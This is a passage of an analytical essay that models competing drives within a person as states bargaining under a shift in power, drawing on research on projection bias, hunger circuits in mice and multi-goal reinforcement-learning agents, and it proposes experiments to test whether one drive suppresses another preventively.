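- Some strengths, such as experience and morale, are impossible to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because they mostly work together with material ones. The vegan cannot give up his childhood memories of his mother's cooking, but they will have less effect if he seldom sits at her table.
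- Strength may come only in large units, as with a state's first nuclear weapon. A person cannot have half a child, however useful a smaller shift might be.
- The source of strength may also be the thing the rising side wants. China may not be willing to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. For the family drive, evenings with his parents are both a source of influence and the reason for moving, so the flat costs it more than the calculation allows.
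- A third party may take advantage. In Chadefaux's three-state model, a state that weakens itself to reassure one neighbour gets worse terms from another, and war with the first may then be the better choice. If the vegan also has an ambition to work abroad, a weaker tie to his parents may satisfy his veganism but leave the family drive with little hope of keeping him in the country.

Guaranteeing D a share of control lets R become as strong as before but keeps R from using its strength over everything. Chadefaux cites research on the role of parliament in seventeenth-century England, and studies of civil wars in which agreements to share military power made peace more likely. D needs a say in later decisions because R cannot credibly promise it later benefits. The vegan might arrange to do the cooking at his parents' house on most days. For this to be worth 0.62 to the vegan drive, he would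 have to cook between four and five dinners a week, if all dinners mattered equally.

Unlike giving up strength, such a guarantee sets a minimum for D, so it works even if R would otherwise take the whole surplus. But the guarantee fails if R can remove it. His mother may start cooking on his days, and if he has come to care mainly about pleasing her, he may let her. A drive that gains influence later may also overturn an arrangement it had no part in. Chadefaux notes a similar problem when a country changes leaders, since the old government cannot guarantee what the new one will do.

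Partial enforcement can be enough. In the shared example, R can take 0.48 per period after the shift, and D can tolerate R taking about 0.38. The penalty only has to reduce R's gain by the difference, about 0.10. Suppose the vegan's sister complains loudly whenever he eats meat outside the agreed family holidays. If her complaints spoil a tenth of what the drives could enjoy, the family drive has no reason to press for more.

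The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, relied on a fairly weak enforcer. France, Germany and the other members gave a High Authority the power to monitor their coal and steel industries, which any war would depend on. It could impose fines but could not physically force a country to obey. Chadefaux argues that monitoring was still useful because it would give early warning, and a lasting breach of such precise rules could hardly be an accident.

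An enforcer can fail because it is too weak or because it changes sides. The sister may enjoy having everyone eat the same meal and stop complaining. A third drive inside the man, such as pride in keeping his word, could also change sides. It might punish him for breaking the compromise, but it might equally come to support the family drive if he gives his mother his word about something else.

Making growth visible helps when D would otherwise act on a mistaken suspicion, though it doesn't change what either drive can secure. Suppose D thinks there is a 70 percent chance that R is growing, which is enough to justify suppression. The man then keeps a diary of what he eats and why, which would show growth nine times in ten if R is growing and one time in ten if it isn't. If the diary shows no growth, the probability that R is growing falls to about 21 percent, and D no longer has reason to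 act, even if the drives would split the surplus evenly. If the diary does show growth, the probability rises to about 95 percent. Visibility therefore protects R only if R is not growing or can stop.

It also gives D information that it could use against R. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control agreements between states. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's notice for a seminar by Vaynman, points out that the same information can reveal a state's other capabilities or possible targets. The vegan's diary might show that he gives way only when his mother has cooked something from his childhood and his father is in a good mood. D would then be reassured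 that the family drive is not growing, but would also know which evenings to avoid.

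## Whether drives look far enough ahead

Every calculation so far assumes that the vegan drive (D) responds to events that may be years away. The man has to foresee how much stronger his wish to please his family (R) will become, and the prospect has to affect what he does now. Unless both conditions hold, he won't take a preventive step, however large the shift.

### How patient the dominant drive has to be

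In the shared example, suppression is worth 0.64 per period to D. Peace is worth up to 1 in the present period and up to 0.52 in each later one. The present carries a weight of 1 − δ, so D has reason to suppress R if

0.64 > (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0.52 = 1 − 0.48δ.

This gives δ > 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. Suppression lowers D's payoff by 0.36 now and raises it by 0.12 in every later period, so the later periods together must carry more than three times the weight of the present one. If R would take the whole surplus after the shift, suppression would gain D 0.32 per later period, and a discount factor of 0.53 would be enough.

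A drive that discounts by 5 percent a year easily passes this test when the move is a year away, but one that discounts by 1 percent a day has reason to act only if the move is less than about four weeks away.

Only D has to look ahead for suppression to be worthwhile. R's discount factor does not appear in the condition because, once R is strong, it can get a steady 0.48 by fighting or a steady share in peace, and discounting affects both equally. If R cared only about the present, D could still have reason to suppress it. R would not give up the 0.16 it could get now by fighting, so peace would be worth at most 0.84 to D in the present period, and the threshold for D's discount factor would fall to 0.625. But if D also cared only about the present, it would prefer peace to suppression, because 0.84 is more than 0.64.

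The one exception is when R is more patient than D, because R can then postpone its gains for longer in return for a larger share later. Suppose the discount factors are 0.95 for R and 0.9 for D. R could take nothing for six more periods after the shift and 0.68 from then on. D would value this at about 0.67, enough to prevent suppression, but would value an even division over time at only 0.57. However, few drives seem likely to survive seven years without any reward.

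Even a patient person may put off a preventive step because their preferences reverse as it approaches, which Ainslie attributes to hyperbolic discounting. Suppression brings the quarrel first and the benefits later, so it looks more attractive from a distance than when it is due. The vegan could decide every week to call off the move the following week, and still not have done it by moving day.

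### When the rival is short-sighted

The online comment that partly blamed social cues and advertising for persistent drinking also argues that, in theory, a far-sighted motive is likely to win eventually against a short-sighted one. Its example is someone who gets drunk at a party and feels terrible the next morning. His short-sighted motive is to have fun and drink, and his far-sighted one is to be productive. In the morning, the far-sighted motive has reason to disempower the other, for example by getting him to commit to not drinking in future. The short-sighted motive does not care enough about the future to resist.

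The commenter adds that many people still keep partying for years. The wish to drink is constantly reinforced and hard to remove completely. It also may not be entirely short-sighted, since someone who has made partying part of his identity has a long-term reason to continue.

The argument seems right about which motive has reason to act, but a motive that doesn't resist in the morning may still resist at night. Someone who vows at breakfast not to drink has to keep that vow at the next party, when the wish to drink is active and can overturn the vow without any foresight. The drive's weakness on the morning after is therefore poor evidence of its influence.

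Patient drives that take turns can keep a truce with each other, but not with a short-sighted rival, because the threat of later retaliation has no effect on it. In de Figueiredo's model with equal turns, patient drives did only slightly better by tolerating each other's arrangements than by locking in their own (0.7 against 0.68). If the rival always cancels what it can, the patient drive gets 0.5 by leaving its arrangements reversible and still gets 0.68 by locking them in. It therefore has reason to bind the person even if neither drive is growing.

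### What it costs to hold a drive down

How long a short-sighted drive survives depends partly on how hard it is to resist. *Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2021) distinguishes two ways to resist a temptation that is already present, suppression and resolve. In suppression, the person keeps his attention off the tempting option or keeps himself from reconsidering its value. Suppression in this sense is more momentary than the lasting removal of a drive. Resolve relies on personal rules. Ainslie compares the two to ways a group of legislators can save an unpopular measure. Suppression is like refusing to recognise opposing speakers while the group holds the floor, and resolve is like attaching the measure to a larger, more popular bill.

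Refusing to consider an option takes effort. Ainslie explains this by proposing that ordinary mental activity is rewarding in itself, and constant vigilance restricts it. He rejects the idea that self-control uses up a kind of fuel. People who only expect a demanding task lose as much self-control as people who have already done one, and attempts to repeat the experiments behind that idea, with corrections for bias, have found a small effect or none.

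This kind of suppression is also unstable because the person keeps asking himself whether the effort is worth it, and each time he may give in. Ainslie points out that the same method can also serve short-sighted options. A man on his third drink can keep his mind off the next morning, just as he kept it off the bar that afternoon.

Looking away from a rival drive therefore takes repeated effort and leaves the rival's influence more or less unchanged. Resolve is better suited to lasting suppression because, in Ainslie's view, it can become an effortless habit. At a discount factor of 0.95, effort that uses up a quarter of the benefits in every period uses up a quarter of their total discounted value, but less than 6 percent if it is needed for only the first five periods.

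In *Resolve is always effortful*, Massin and Gauchot (2021) argue against Ainslie that resolve never becomes effortless, and that his effortless cases are habits left by earlier resolve. This hardly affects the calculation, since on both views the effort can end.

A failed resolution can make matters worse. Ainslie describes a student who tries to speak up in class and loses her nerve. She may take this as evidence that she is shy in general, and avoid trying again to protect her courage in other situations. She ends up believing that she can't talk in class, and can no longer make a credible resolution to do so. If the vegan vows never to eat meat at his parents' house and breaks the vow twice, he may likewise come to treat their house as a place where his veganism doesn't apply, and the attempt would then have strengthened the family drive.

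### Whether drives can plan

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who studies how intelligent agents work, argues that the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal. He therefore expects any goal that can learn from experience to develop ways of avoiding or winning such conflicts. In *Coalitional agency*, he describes agents, including people and AI systems, as coalitions, and makes three assumptions:

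- An agent's goals behave like subagents that pursue their own interests and understand their situation, so that they try to preserve themselves.
- The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the others over how they develop.
- Outside incentives do not dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect the bargaining positions of its goals and how easily these can make binding agreements.

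Preventive suppression depends mainly on the assumption that subagents understand their situation. Ngo defends this assumption by arguing that inner conflict in humans is hard to describe any other way. He grants that it is speculative, and less plausible for simpler, lower-level subagents. A subagent that corresponds to a broad worldview, possibly the man's veganism, might understand its situation, but one that corresponds to a liking for roast chicken probably doesn't.

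Ngo also asks, as a question for research, what could make agreements between subagents binding when nobody enforces them. He tentatively answers that a person who breaks his past self's commitments has little reason to expect his future self to keep the ones he makes now. Since everyone gains from being able to trust himself, people may converge on keeping their word. If he is right, R could credibly promise restraint, and D would have less reason to suppress it. But the argument seems weakest after a permanent shift, because a drive that expects to stay in control needs its future self's loyalty less.

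Shard theory gives less support to the idea that drives plan ahead. In an online summary, LawrenceC writes that the components of an agent are not always well modelled as rational agents. By default, shards make bids to a planner, using whatever methods reinforcement has taught them, and do not plan themselves. If a baby's memories of drinking juice have tended to lead to plans that end in more juice, the baby's juice shard will learn to call up those memories at opportune times. But if the shard has never drawn the planner's attention to a nearby juice pouch, we should not expect it to try this any more than some other random action, even if it would work well.

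Another writer replied that some subagents pursue goals, while others are "habitual" and mostly carry out reinforced strategies. Reinforcement can make these habits look planned. For example, if a person's anger often causes harm, whatever blocks it, such as a sudden feeling of confusion, may be rewarded. Eventually the person seems to have a part that wants to keep the anger down.

This would be suppression without foresight, which we can expect to differ from the preventive kind. It develops only after the harm has happened several times, so it might protect a man who has often lapsed at his parents' house, but not one who is about to live there for the first time. It also depends on how things turn out for the whole person, so a habit that destroyed a fifth of everything he enjoyed would be hard to learn this way, even though a drive with foresight could have reason to accept that loss.

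A position in between is that drives don't need to plan if the person can. Suppose he pictures himself at his parents' table in a year's time with a plate of chicken in front of him. His veganism responds to the picture much as it would to a real plate, and he starts looking for ways to avoid the scene. His foresight then serves whichever drive is active while he is planning, even a simple one. This position is compatible with LawrenceC's account and seems the most plausible of the three, because it requires only that people can imagine the future and react to what they imagine.

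Drives that are active in calm moments have an advantage in shaping a person's plans. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) note in *Predicting Hunger* that people in an aroused state, such as strong hunger, are usually too focused on the present to make decisions about the future. A drive that is active only at such times would rarely influence the person's plans. The vegan, by contrast, does most of his planning in his flat, where his veganism is dominant.

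But he has to imagine a change in himself as well as in his surroundings. If he pictures himself at the table with his present convictions, he will expect to refuse the chicken and have no reason to prevent anything.

### How accurately people foresee a change

Read and van Leeuwen tested how well people allow for daily changes in their own hunger. They offered employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered in a week. The employees chose between healthy snacks (apples and bananas) and unhealthy ones (crisps, nuts and chocolate bars). Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The researchers split each of these groups by whether the snack would arrive after lunch or in the late afternoon, which gave four groups of 50. When they returned with the snacks, they let everyone choose again.

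| When choosing in advance | When receiving the snack | Unhealthy choice in advance | Unhealthy choice on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Sated | 42% | 82% |
| Sated | Sated | 26% | 70% |

The figures in the last column are approximate, and follow from the number of people in each group who changed their minds.

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, take the advance choices as evidence that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. They model a predicted taste as a weighted average of the person's present taste, with weight α, and true future taste, with weight 1 − α. If the choices of the groups whose state stayed the same reflect their true tastes, hunger raises the demand for unhealthy snacks by 52 percentage points. People who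 had just eaten and expected to be hungry allowed for 30 of those points, or 58 percent of the change, so α was roughly 0.4. Hungry people who expected to be sated allowed for 36 points, or 69 percent.

The choices on the day show a separate effect. People who were hungry both times could judge their future hunger by how they felt when they first chose, yet they still picked unhealthy snacks more often when the food was in front of them than they had in advance. Read and van Leeuwen doubt that poor prediction explains this. They think people were trying to impose self-control on their later selves that they would not accept in the present, like a smoker who promises to quit after a last cigarette. This resembles a dominant drive's attempt to restrict a later one. Without enforcement the attempt mostly failed, as about 70 of the 99 people who had planned to eat fruit changed their minds, compared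 with 5 of the 101 who had planned to eat something unhealthy.

There seems to be no direct replication of this experiment. de-Magistris and Gracia (2016), in *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers’ Food Preferences*, came closest. They thought the time of day might have influenced the earlier results, so they ran every session before lunch and fed their 98 participants partway through. The participants bid real money for cheese that they would receive the next day, either before or after lunch. People who were hungry and expected to be hungry bid an average of €1.29 per 100 grams, while those who were sated and expected to be sated bid €1.00. Sated people who expected to be hungry bid €1.22, and hungry people who expected to be sated bid €1.15. By the same calculation as before, sated people foresaw about three quarters of the change and hungry people about half. However, everyone bid first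 while hungry and then while sated, so repeated bidding could account for some of the difference.

A study of thirst gave a more mixed result. In *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow*, Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) gave pretzels to about half of 198 students, then asked all of them whether they would like pretzels or water the next day. Pretzels were the choice of 20 percent of those who had eaten them and 21 percent of the others. Making students thirsty therefore had no visible effect on their choices for the next day, although thirstier students in both groups were more likely to choose water.

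Researchers disagree on how firmly the evidence links hunger to food choice. *The impact of hunger on indulgent food choices is moderated by healthy eating concerns* (2024) describes the findings as mixed, while *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice* (2026) treats the effect as well established.

Hunger also passes within hours, whereas the vegan expects a lasting change. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people rated life on kidney dialysis from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Non-patients predicted a rating of 0.39, but patients gave it 0.56. People seem to underestimate how far they would adapt, which supports the idea that they also underestimate lasting changes in themselves. However, the study compared patients with other people rather than following the same people over time.

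There is little direct evidence about whether people can foresee the growth of a drive. *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (Acland and Levy, 2015) seemed to show that people fail to foresee a growing habit. Participants who were paid to go to the gym reportedly kept going more often after the payments stopped, which they had not predicted. But a published comment on the paper showed that the correct estimates do not confirm any lasting habit.

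### What underestimating the shift changes

Suppose the vegan foresees 58 percent of the rise in R's influence, the same share as the people who had just eaten foresaw. He then expects a rise of 0.23 instead of 0.4, and peace seems worth up to 0.67 to D instead of 0.54. Suppression is worth 0.64, so he leaves R alone. Once he has moved and felt the full change, suppression is worth only 0.32 to D, and D can no longer gain by it.

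The figure of 58 percent comes from snacks and may not apply to anything as complicated as family life. It is more useful to ask how much of the rise D has to foresee before it has reason to act:

| How R's influence rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | Who keeps the later surplus | Share of the rise that D must foresee |
|---|---|---|
| In one period | D | 68% |
| In one period | Both equally | 37% |
| In one period | R | 6% |
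| Over five periods | D | 95% |

Underestimating R's rise therefore matters little if R will dictate terms once it is strong, because even a small expected rise then gives D reason to act. It matters most when the change is gradual and D expects to keep a good share afterwards. In the five-period case, an error of a twentieth is enough to leave D with no reason to act.

The same bias can also make suppression look better than it is. A vow the vegan makes in his flat has to hold at his parents' house, and if he underestimates how he will feel there, he will overestimate the vow's chances. Suppose he thinks R would win a contest 15 percent of the time instead of 20. Suppression then seems worth 0.68 to D, slightly more than the 0.67 he expects from peace, so he goes ahead.

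When a drive grows slowly, preventive suppression is therefore probably rarer than the model predicts. People who attempt it will often be overconfident, and many of their vows will fail. A drinker who swears off alcohol while still hungover is a likely example.

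## How preventive suppression would show, and what experiments have found

A drinker who swears off alcohol while hungover may be acting against a desire to drink that he expects to return by the weekend. Or the thought of a drink may just repel him because he feels sick. The vow sounds the same either way, so to tell whether it was preventive, we would have to know when he makes such vows and what would lead him to stop making them.

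Most evidence about competing drives, such as frightened animals that stop eating or hungry ones that take risks, does not show that a drive responds to how strong its rival will become.

### What would set prevention apart

If the model is right, preventive suppression should have four features:

- It comes while the rising drive (R) is still weak. In the shared example, the dominant drive (D) has reason to act before the vegan moves home and none afterwards.
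- It becomes more likely as the expected shift grows, and depends very little on R's present influence.
- It wastes something that both drives could have enjoyed.
- It stops when the shift becomes slow enough or when something can enforce a deal.

The claim about R's present influence follows from the basic test. In the shared example, D gains 0.64 − 0.544 = 0.096 from suppressing R. If the expected shift were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the gain would be 0.172. If R started at 0.3 instead of 0.2 and still rose by 0.4, the gain would be 0.092. Adding 0.1 to the expected shift therefore changes the gain 19 times as much as adding 0.1 to R's present influence.

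None of these features is conclusive by itself. Waste, for example, can come from a failure to coordinate, as when someone takes so long to choose between two films that he misses both.

There are also simpler explanations for one drive inhibiting another. The drives may just compete for action, so that whichever is stronger at that moment wins. Some drives may always outrank others. Or a habit, learned or evolved, may do the work of foresight. A young squirrel buries nuts before it has ever seen a winter, because evolution favoured squirrels that did. These explanations make different predictions:

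| Explanation | A forecast that R will grow, with present strengths unchanged | A situation the agent has never met | A deal becomes enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | More suppression | Suppression can occur | Suppression stops |
| Competition for action | No change | The stronger drive wins | No change |
| Fixed priority | No change | The usual ranking holds | No change |
| Habit | A change only if similar warnings mattered in the past | No suppression, unless an old cue is present | The habit continues until the agent unlearns it |

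A convincing test would therefore change the forecast without changing the drives' present strengths, in a situation that is new to the agent.

### Hunger and its rivals in mice

Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger-Driven Motivational State Competition*, tested how far hunger overrides other drives. They used mice that were hungry because they had gone without food, or because the researchers had activated their AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that drive eating. Medical Xpress' *Hunger may be more motivating than thirst, anxiety, or fear* (2016) describes several of the tests:

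- Thirsty mice that were also hungry, after 24 hours without food or through AgRP activation, ate more and drank less than mice that were only thirsty.
- Hungry mice spent more time in the exposed centre of an arena, or in a chamber that smelled of fox, if there was food there. Sated mice preferred the safer places.
- Mice that had lived alone chose a chamber with food over one with another mouse if they were hungry, and the other mouse if they were not.

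Hunger often had these effects only when the mice could get at food. We would expect this if the drives were competing to control behaviour, because control would do little to satisfy hunger when there was nothing to eat.

Michael Krashes, the senior author, interpreted the results as showing that hunger neurons can "anticipate the benefits of searching for food". But expecting a meal is different from expecting another drive to become stronger. The AgRP neurons also became more active when another mouse was nearby. Krashes thinks this may be a response to competition for food, but that competition would be between animals rather than between drives in the same animal.

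Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019), in *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, later varied how hungry male mice were and put a sexually receptive female into each male's cage for 20 minutes. The males had eaten freely, fasted for 18 hours, fasted for 48 hours, or eaten freely and had their AgRP neurons artificially activated, with 16 mice in each group. When food was present, hungrier males spent less time on mating behaviour, and those with activated neurons spent the least. When there was no food, the males spent about the same time on it however hungry they were. The outcome therefore depended on their current hunger and whether food was available. The males had no cue that they would be hungrier later, so the experiment could not show whether they would have prepared for that.

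The female's presence also made the males eat less, however hungry they were. After she left, they ate more than when no female had visited. Mating had postponed their eating without weakening their hunger, so it did not produce the lasting suppression that the model requires.

Hunger and mating each reduce the other, which is evidence against a fixed priority among drives. Studies of pain provide more such evidence. The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* reports that hungry mice licked an inflamed paw less than other mice did, but reacted just as much to brief pain from heat or pressure. In unpublished work from the laboratory of the biologist Nicholas Betley, mice that smelled a predator went for food only when the researchers activated many of their hunger neurons. The number needed varied from mouse to mouse.

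### Mice that are both hungry and thirsty

Prevention might be easier to find between two drives of similar strength, because each could soon lose control to the other. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty hundreds of choices between food and water. Each mouse faced two spouts with its head held still, and when it smelled a certain odour, the spout it licked first determined which reward it got. The main results come from 15 mice in 22 sessions.

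The mice made long runs of the same choice and then switched suddenly. When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90 percent of the time. The run lengths fitted a random process with about a 6 percent chance of switching at each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. If one need had a fixed priority, the mice would have satisfied it completely before turning to the other. If they had always served the greater need, they would have ended up alternating regularly.

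These results can be explained without assuming that the drive in control held on because it expected to lose its turn. The timing of the switches did not depend significantly on which rewards the mouse had collected before. The mice were also more likely to switch after a longer wait, although their needs had not changed in the meantime. Richman and colleagues reproduced these patterns with a model in which brain activity drifts at random between a state for seeking food and a state for seeking water. Hunger makes the food state harder to leave, and thirst does the same for the water state, but the model contains no forecast of either need.

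The researchers could predict a mouse's next choice from its brain activity in the second before the odour arrived. About a fifth of the recorded neurons carried information about that choice. This shows that the mouse was already in a food-seeking or water-seeking state, not that it was predicting anything.

They also produced thirst artificially in hungry mice that were not thirsty, by stimulating certain neurons for ten seconds at a time. The mice sometimes switched to water and sometimes kept eating. When they switched, they tended to keep choosing water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended. Each burst was a brief shift in power that the researchers controlled exactly, but the mice had no warning of it. A test of preventive suppression would have needed a warning, such as a tone before each burst, and some way for the mice to protect their eating before the thirst arrived.

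### Hunger and the care of young

*Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (Cao, Ammari and colleagues, 2025) reports the result that looks most like suppression. Virgin female mice usually ignore or care for pups, but about 60 percent attacked them after roughly three hours without food. A longer fast did not raise the proportion further, and fewer mice attacked once they had eaten again.

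The hungry mice did not seem to mistake the pups for food. The sight or smell of food normally quiets AgRP neurons, but these neurons became more active when the mice investigated a pup. AgRP neurons also release neuropeptide Y, a chemical that inhibits cells involved in parenting. In the aggressive mice, the proportion of silent cells in the region containing those parenting cells had doubled.

A mouse that kills a pup permanently removes something that activates its parental drive, so the attack is closer to Powell's contest than a choice between food and water is. But the timing doesn't fit prevention, because the attacks followed present hunger and became rarer after a meal. Cao and colleagues also produced attacks in mice that had eaten normally and had no food shortage to prepare for. When they stimulated the connection from the AgRP neurons to the parenting region for 30 minutes before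 the mice met a pup, all five mice attacked.

The effect of hunger also depended on the mouse's hormonal cycle: 70 percent of hungry females attacked pups at one stage, but only 32 percent did at another. The most plausible explanation is an evolved response to hunger and hormones. It may have evolved because raising young takes a lot of energy, which is hard to supply when food is scarce. If so, the mouse could respond this way without foreseeing a shortage. A better test of foresight would be to teach well-fed females that a signal precedes a long fast, and see whether the signal alone changes how they treat pups.

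The inhibition works in both directions. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, a 2026 review, describes evidence that hungry mice can eat less when pups are present, and that activating certain neurons in the parenting region has the same effect. Such mutual inhibition is a simple way for a brain to settle on one activity at a time.

Hunger might also have a lasting effect on a rival drive without any forecast of that drive's growth. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) activated AgRP neurons in mice and measured dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and learning. The mice released more dopamine than usual in response to food and less in response to cocaine. If dopamine strengthens whatever an animal has just done, as many theories of learning hold, a mouse that took cocaine while hungry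 might form a weaker habit. The researchers did not test this. If it happens, one drive could put a lasting limit on another's growth just by being strong at the right moment. An observer would see early and lasting suppression, and might wrongly conclude that hunger had anticipated the habit.

The brain mechanisms are still too poorly understood to settle the matter directly. *Balancing acts*, another 2026 review, notes that researchers know much less about how the circuits for eating, anxiety and social behaviour work together than about how each works alone.

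### Artificial agents with several goals

Artificial agents should be easier to test, because a researcher can choose what each drive is rewarded for and inspect everything the agent learns. But the existing experiments had other purposes.

Researchers working on shard theory studied a neural network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on where the cheese was. They could also alter its route by changing individual parts of the network, and different parts had different effects. So the network seems to have learned at least two goals, which different situations activate to different degrees. The discussion of *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* suggests treating these goals as two shards,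 one for the cheese and one for the corner, with the distance to the cheese as part of the context.

This is evidence that learned goals can depend on context, but not that one goal prepares for the activation of another. In early discussions of shard theory, people asked whether a shard ever steers behaviour away from contexts that would activate an opposing shard. No published test seems to answer this question.

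The maze network would allow a simple test. Suppose two routes to the corner are equally long, but one passes close to the cheese. If the two goals only compete over the next move, the cheese should draw the network toward the route near it or make no difference. If the corner goal also steers the network away from places where the cheese goal would grow stronger, the network should take the other route. Researchers could then lengthen that route step by step to measure how much farther the network will go to avoid the cheese.

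The result would probably be negative, because the cheese and the corner were always close together in training, so the network never gained anything by avoiding cheese. For the same reason, though, a positive result would be hard to explain as a habit.

The environment suggested in the shard-modelling proposal would be less suitable. Its agent gets +1 for eating a doughnut, loses 10 several steps later, and may get +0.5 for avoiding a room that contains one. The +0.5 would directly teach the agent to avoid doughnut rooms, so avoidance would not be evidence of foresight. The discussion of the proposal includes a useful preliminary check. It would count against the bidding model if no consistent rule linked contexts to bids and predicted what the agent does, or if the only rule that worked was a list of every situation with the move made in it.

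In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built an agent that more closely fits the description of separate drives. It moves around a grid containing four resources, such as water or sugar, and its internal level of each falls steadily unless it finds more. Each level has its own learner, which gets a reward only for bringing that level closer to its target. Each learner rates every possible move, and the agent makes the move with the highest total rating.

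The researchers compared this agent with a single learner that tried to keep all four levels on target. Over 30,000 steps, the agent with separate learners stabilised its levels sooner and needed hardly any random exploration. Halfway through, they held one level at 20, although its target was 5. The other three levels stayed stable in the agent with separate learners, but in the single learner they were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

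Fixing one level suddenly changed the balance between drives, but no signal announced the change and no learner could do anything lasting in response. The learners were also very short-sighted. With a discount factor of 0.5 per step, they valued a benefit ten steps away at less than a thousandth of the same benefit received immediately.

More patience would probably not have been enough. The agent used Q-learning, which in its standard form values a move by assuming that the learner will choose every later move and choose the best one. A drive that learns this way cannot account for losing control to another drive, so it has no reason to prevent that loss.

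The experiment does suggest a drawback to suppression. Dulberg and colleagues think their agent explores well because each learner gets dragged to places it would not have chosen and can discover something useful there. A drive that removed its rivals would lose these discoveries, which matter most when the surroundings are changing. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a later study of such agents, suggests that adapting to complex, changing environments may explain why people have long seemed to consist of several selves. But according to *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the sub-agents in that study compete when the agent selects an action, so they are again competing over its next move rather than for lasting control.

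### An experiment that could decide

A direct test needs two drives whose influence the experimenter knows, a forecast of how that influence will change, and a way to remove one of the drives at some loss. An artificial agent playing a simple game could meet all three requirements.

The agent contains two learners and collects blue and red tokens over many rounds. One learner, D, gets a reward only for blue tokens, and the other, R, only for red ones. In each round, a lottery gives one of them control, and the agent collects only that learner's tokens. R's influence, p, is its chance of winning the lottery. A display shows how and when p will change.

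Before each lottery, D can pull a lever that starts a contest for lasting control. R wins with probability p. The loser never gets control again, and a fifth of all later tokens disappear (d = 0.2).

If D leaves the lever alone, it can expect 1 − p in every round. Pulling the lever costs D an average of d(1 − p) per round compared with a peace in which nothing changes. If R's influence is about to rise by Δ in the next round, peace costs D an average of δΔ. D therefore has reason to pull the lever if

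δΔ > d(1 − p).

With p at 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.95, the shift has to be larger than about 0.17. This is lower than the 0.27 in the shared example because R cannot make any concessions in this game. The main conditions would be:

| R's influence | D's average if it waits | D's average if it pulls the lever | Prediction if D looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | Leave R alone |
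| Stays at 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.32 | Leave R alone |
| Jumps from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.64 | Leave R alone |
| Jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.64 | Suppress R |
| Rises from 0.2 to 0.6 over 20 rounds | 0.56 | 0.64 | Suppress R |
| Rises from 0.2 to 0.6 over 80 rounds | 0.71 | 0.64 | Leave R alone |

The most informative comparison is between a rival that stays at 0.6 and one that is at 0.2 but about to jump. If D pulls the lever only against the weaker rival, the rival's present strength cannot be the reason. If the rise takes 80 rounds, D should not pull the lever at any point, because the remaining rise is always too small and slow to make pulling it worthwhile.

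To test enforcement, the experimenter could add a button that permanently fixes R's chance of control at 0.3. D would then get 0.7, more than the 0.64 it can expect from the lever, so it should press the button before a large jump. R would also do better with 0.3 than with the 0.16 it could expect from a contest. If the button's effect ended as soon as the jump occurred, D should go back to the lever. Both versions offer the same deal at first, so a difference in D's choices would show that D was responding to whether the deal would last.

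The training matters as much as the game. Each learner has to estimate what it will actually receive, including in rounds the other learner controls, which rules out standard Q-learning. The agent must also be able to plan by combining things it learned separately. It could learn what the display means in games without a lever, and what the lever does in games where R's influence never changes. In the test, it would see a forecast and a working lever together for the first time. Only its first few choices would count, because after that it could have formed a habit of pulling the lever before a jump.

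Three comparisons would guard against misreading the results:

- An agent with a single reward for tokens of either colour should never pull the lever, because doing so always destroys a fifth of the total. If it does, it has probably misunderstood the game.
- An agent whose display shows random numbers should not respond to them once it has learned that they predict nothing.
- The same agent should first solve a puzzle that requires it to combine two separately learned facts but involves no conflict between drives. Otherwise, failure to pull the lever might only show that it cannot plan.

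A positive result would show that a drive built to look ahead can suppress another preventively, but not that drives come to look ahead by themselves in ordinary learning. To test that, the experimenter would have to train a single network on both colours without separating the learners, check whether it develops distinct goals as the maze network did, and only then introduce the forecast and the lever.

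A version with mice could use the fact that hunger often overrides thirst only when food is accessible. A thirsty but well-fed mouse could learn that pressing a lever closes off the food for the rest of the day and also reduces its water by a fifth. Separately, it could learn that a high tone comes before strong activation of its hunger neurons and a low tone before weak activation. The experiment would then test whether the mouse presses the lever more often after the high tone the first time it has the chance. Closing off the food would be bad for a mouse that is about to be very hungry, so a general wish to avoid discomfort would not easily explain more pressing after the high tone.
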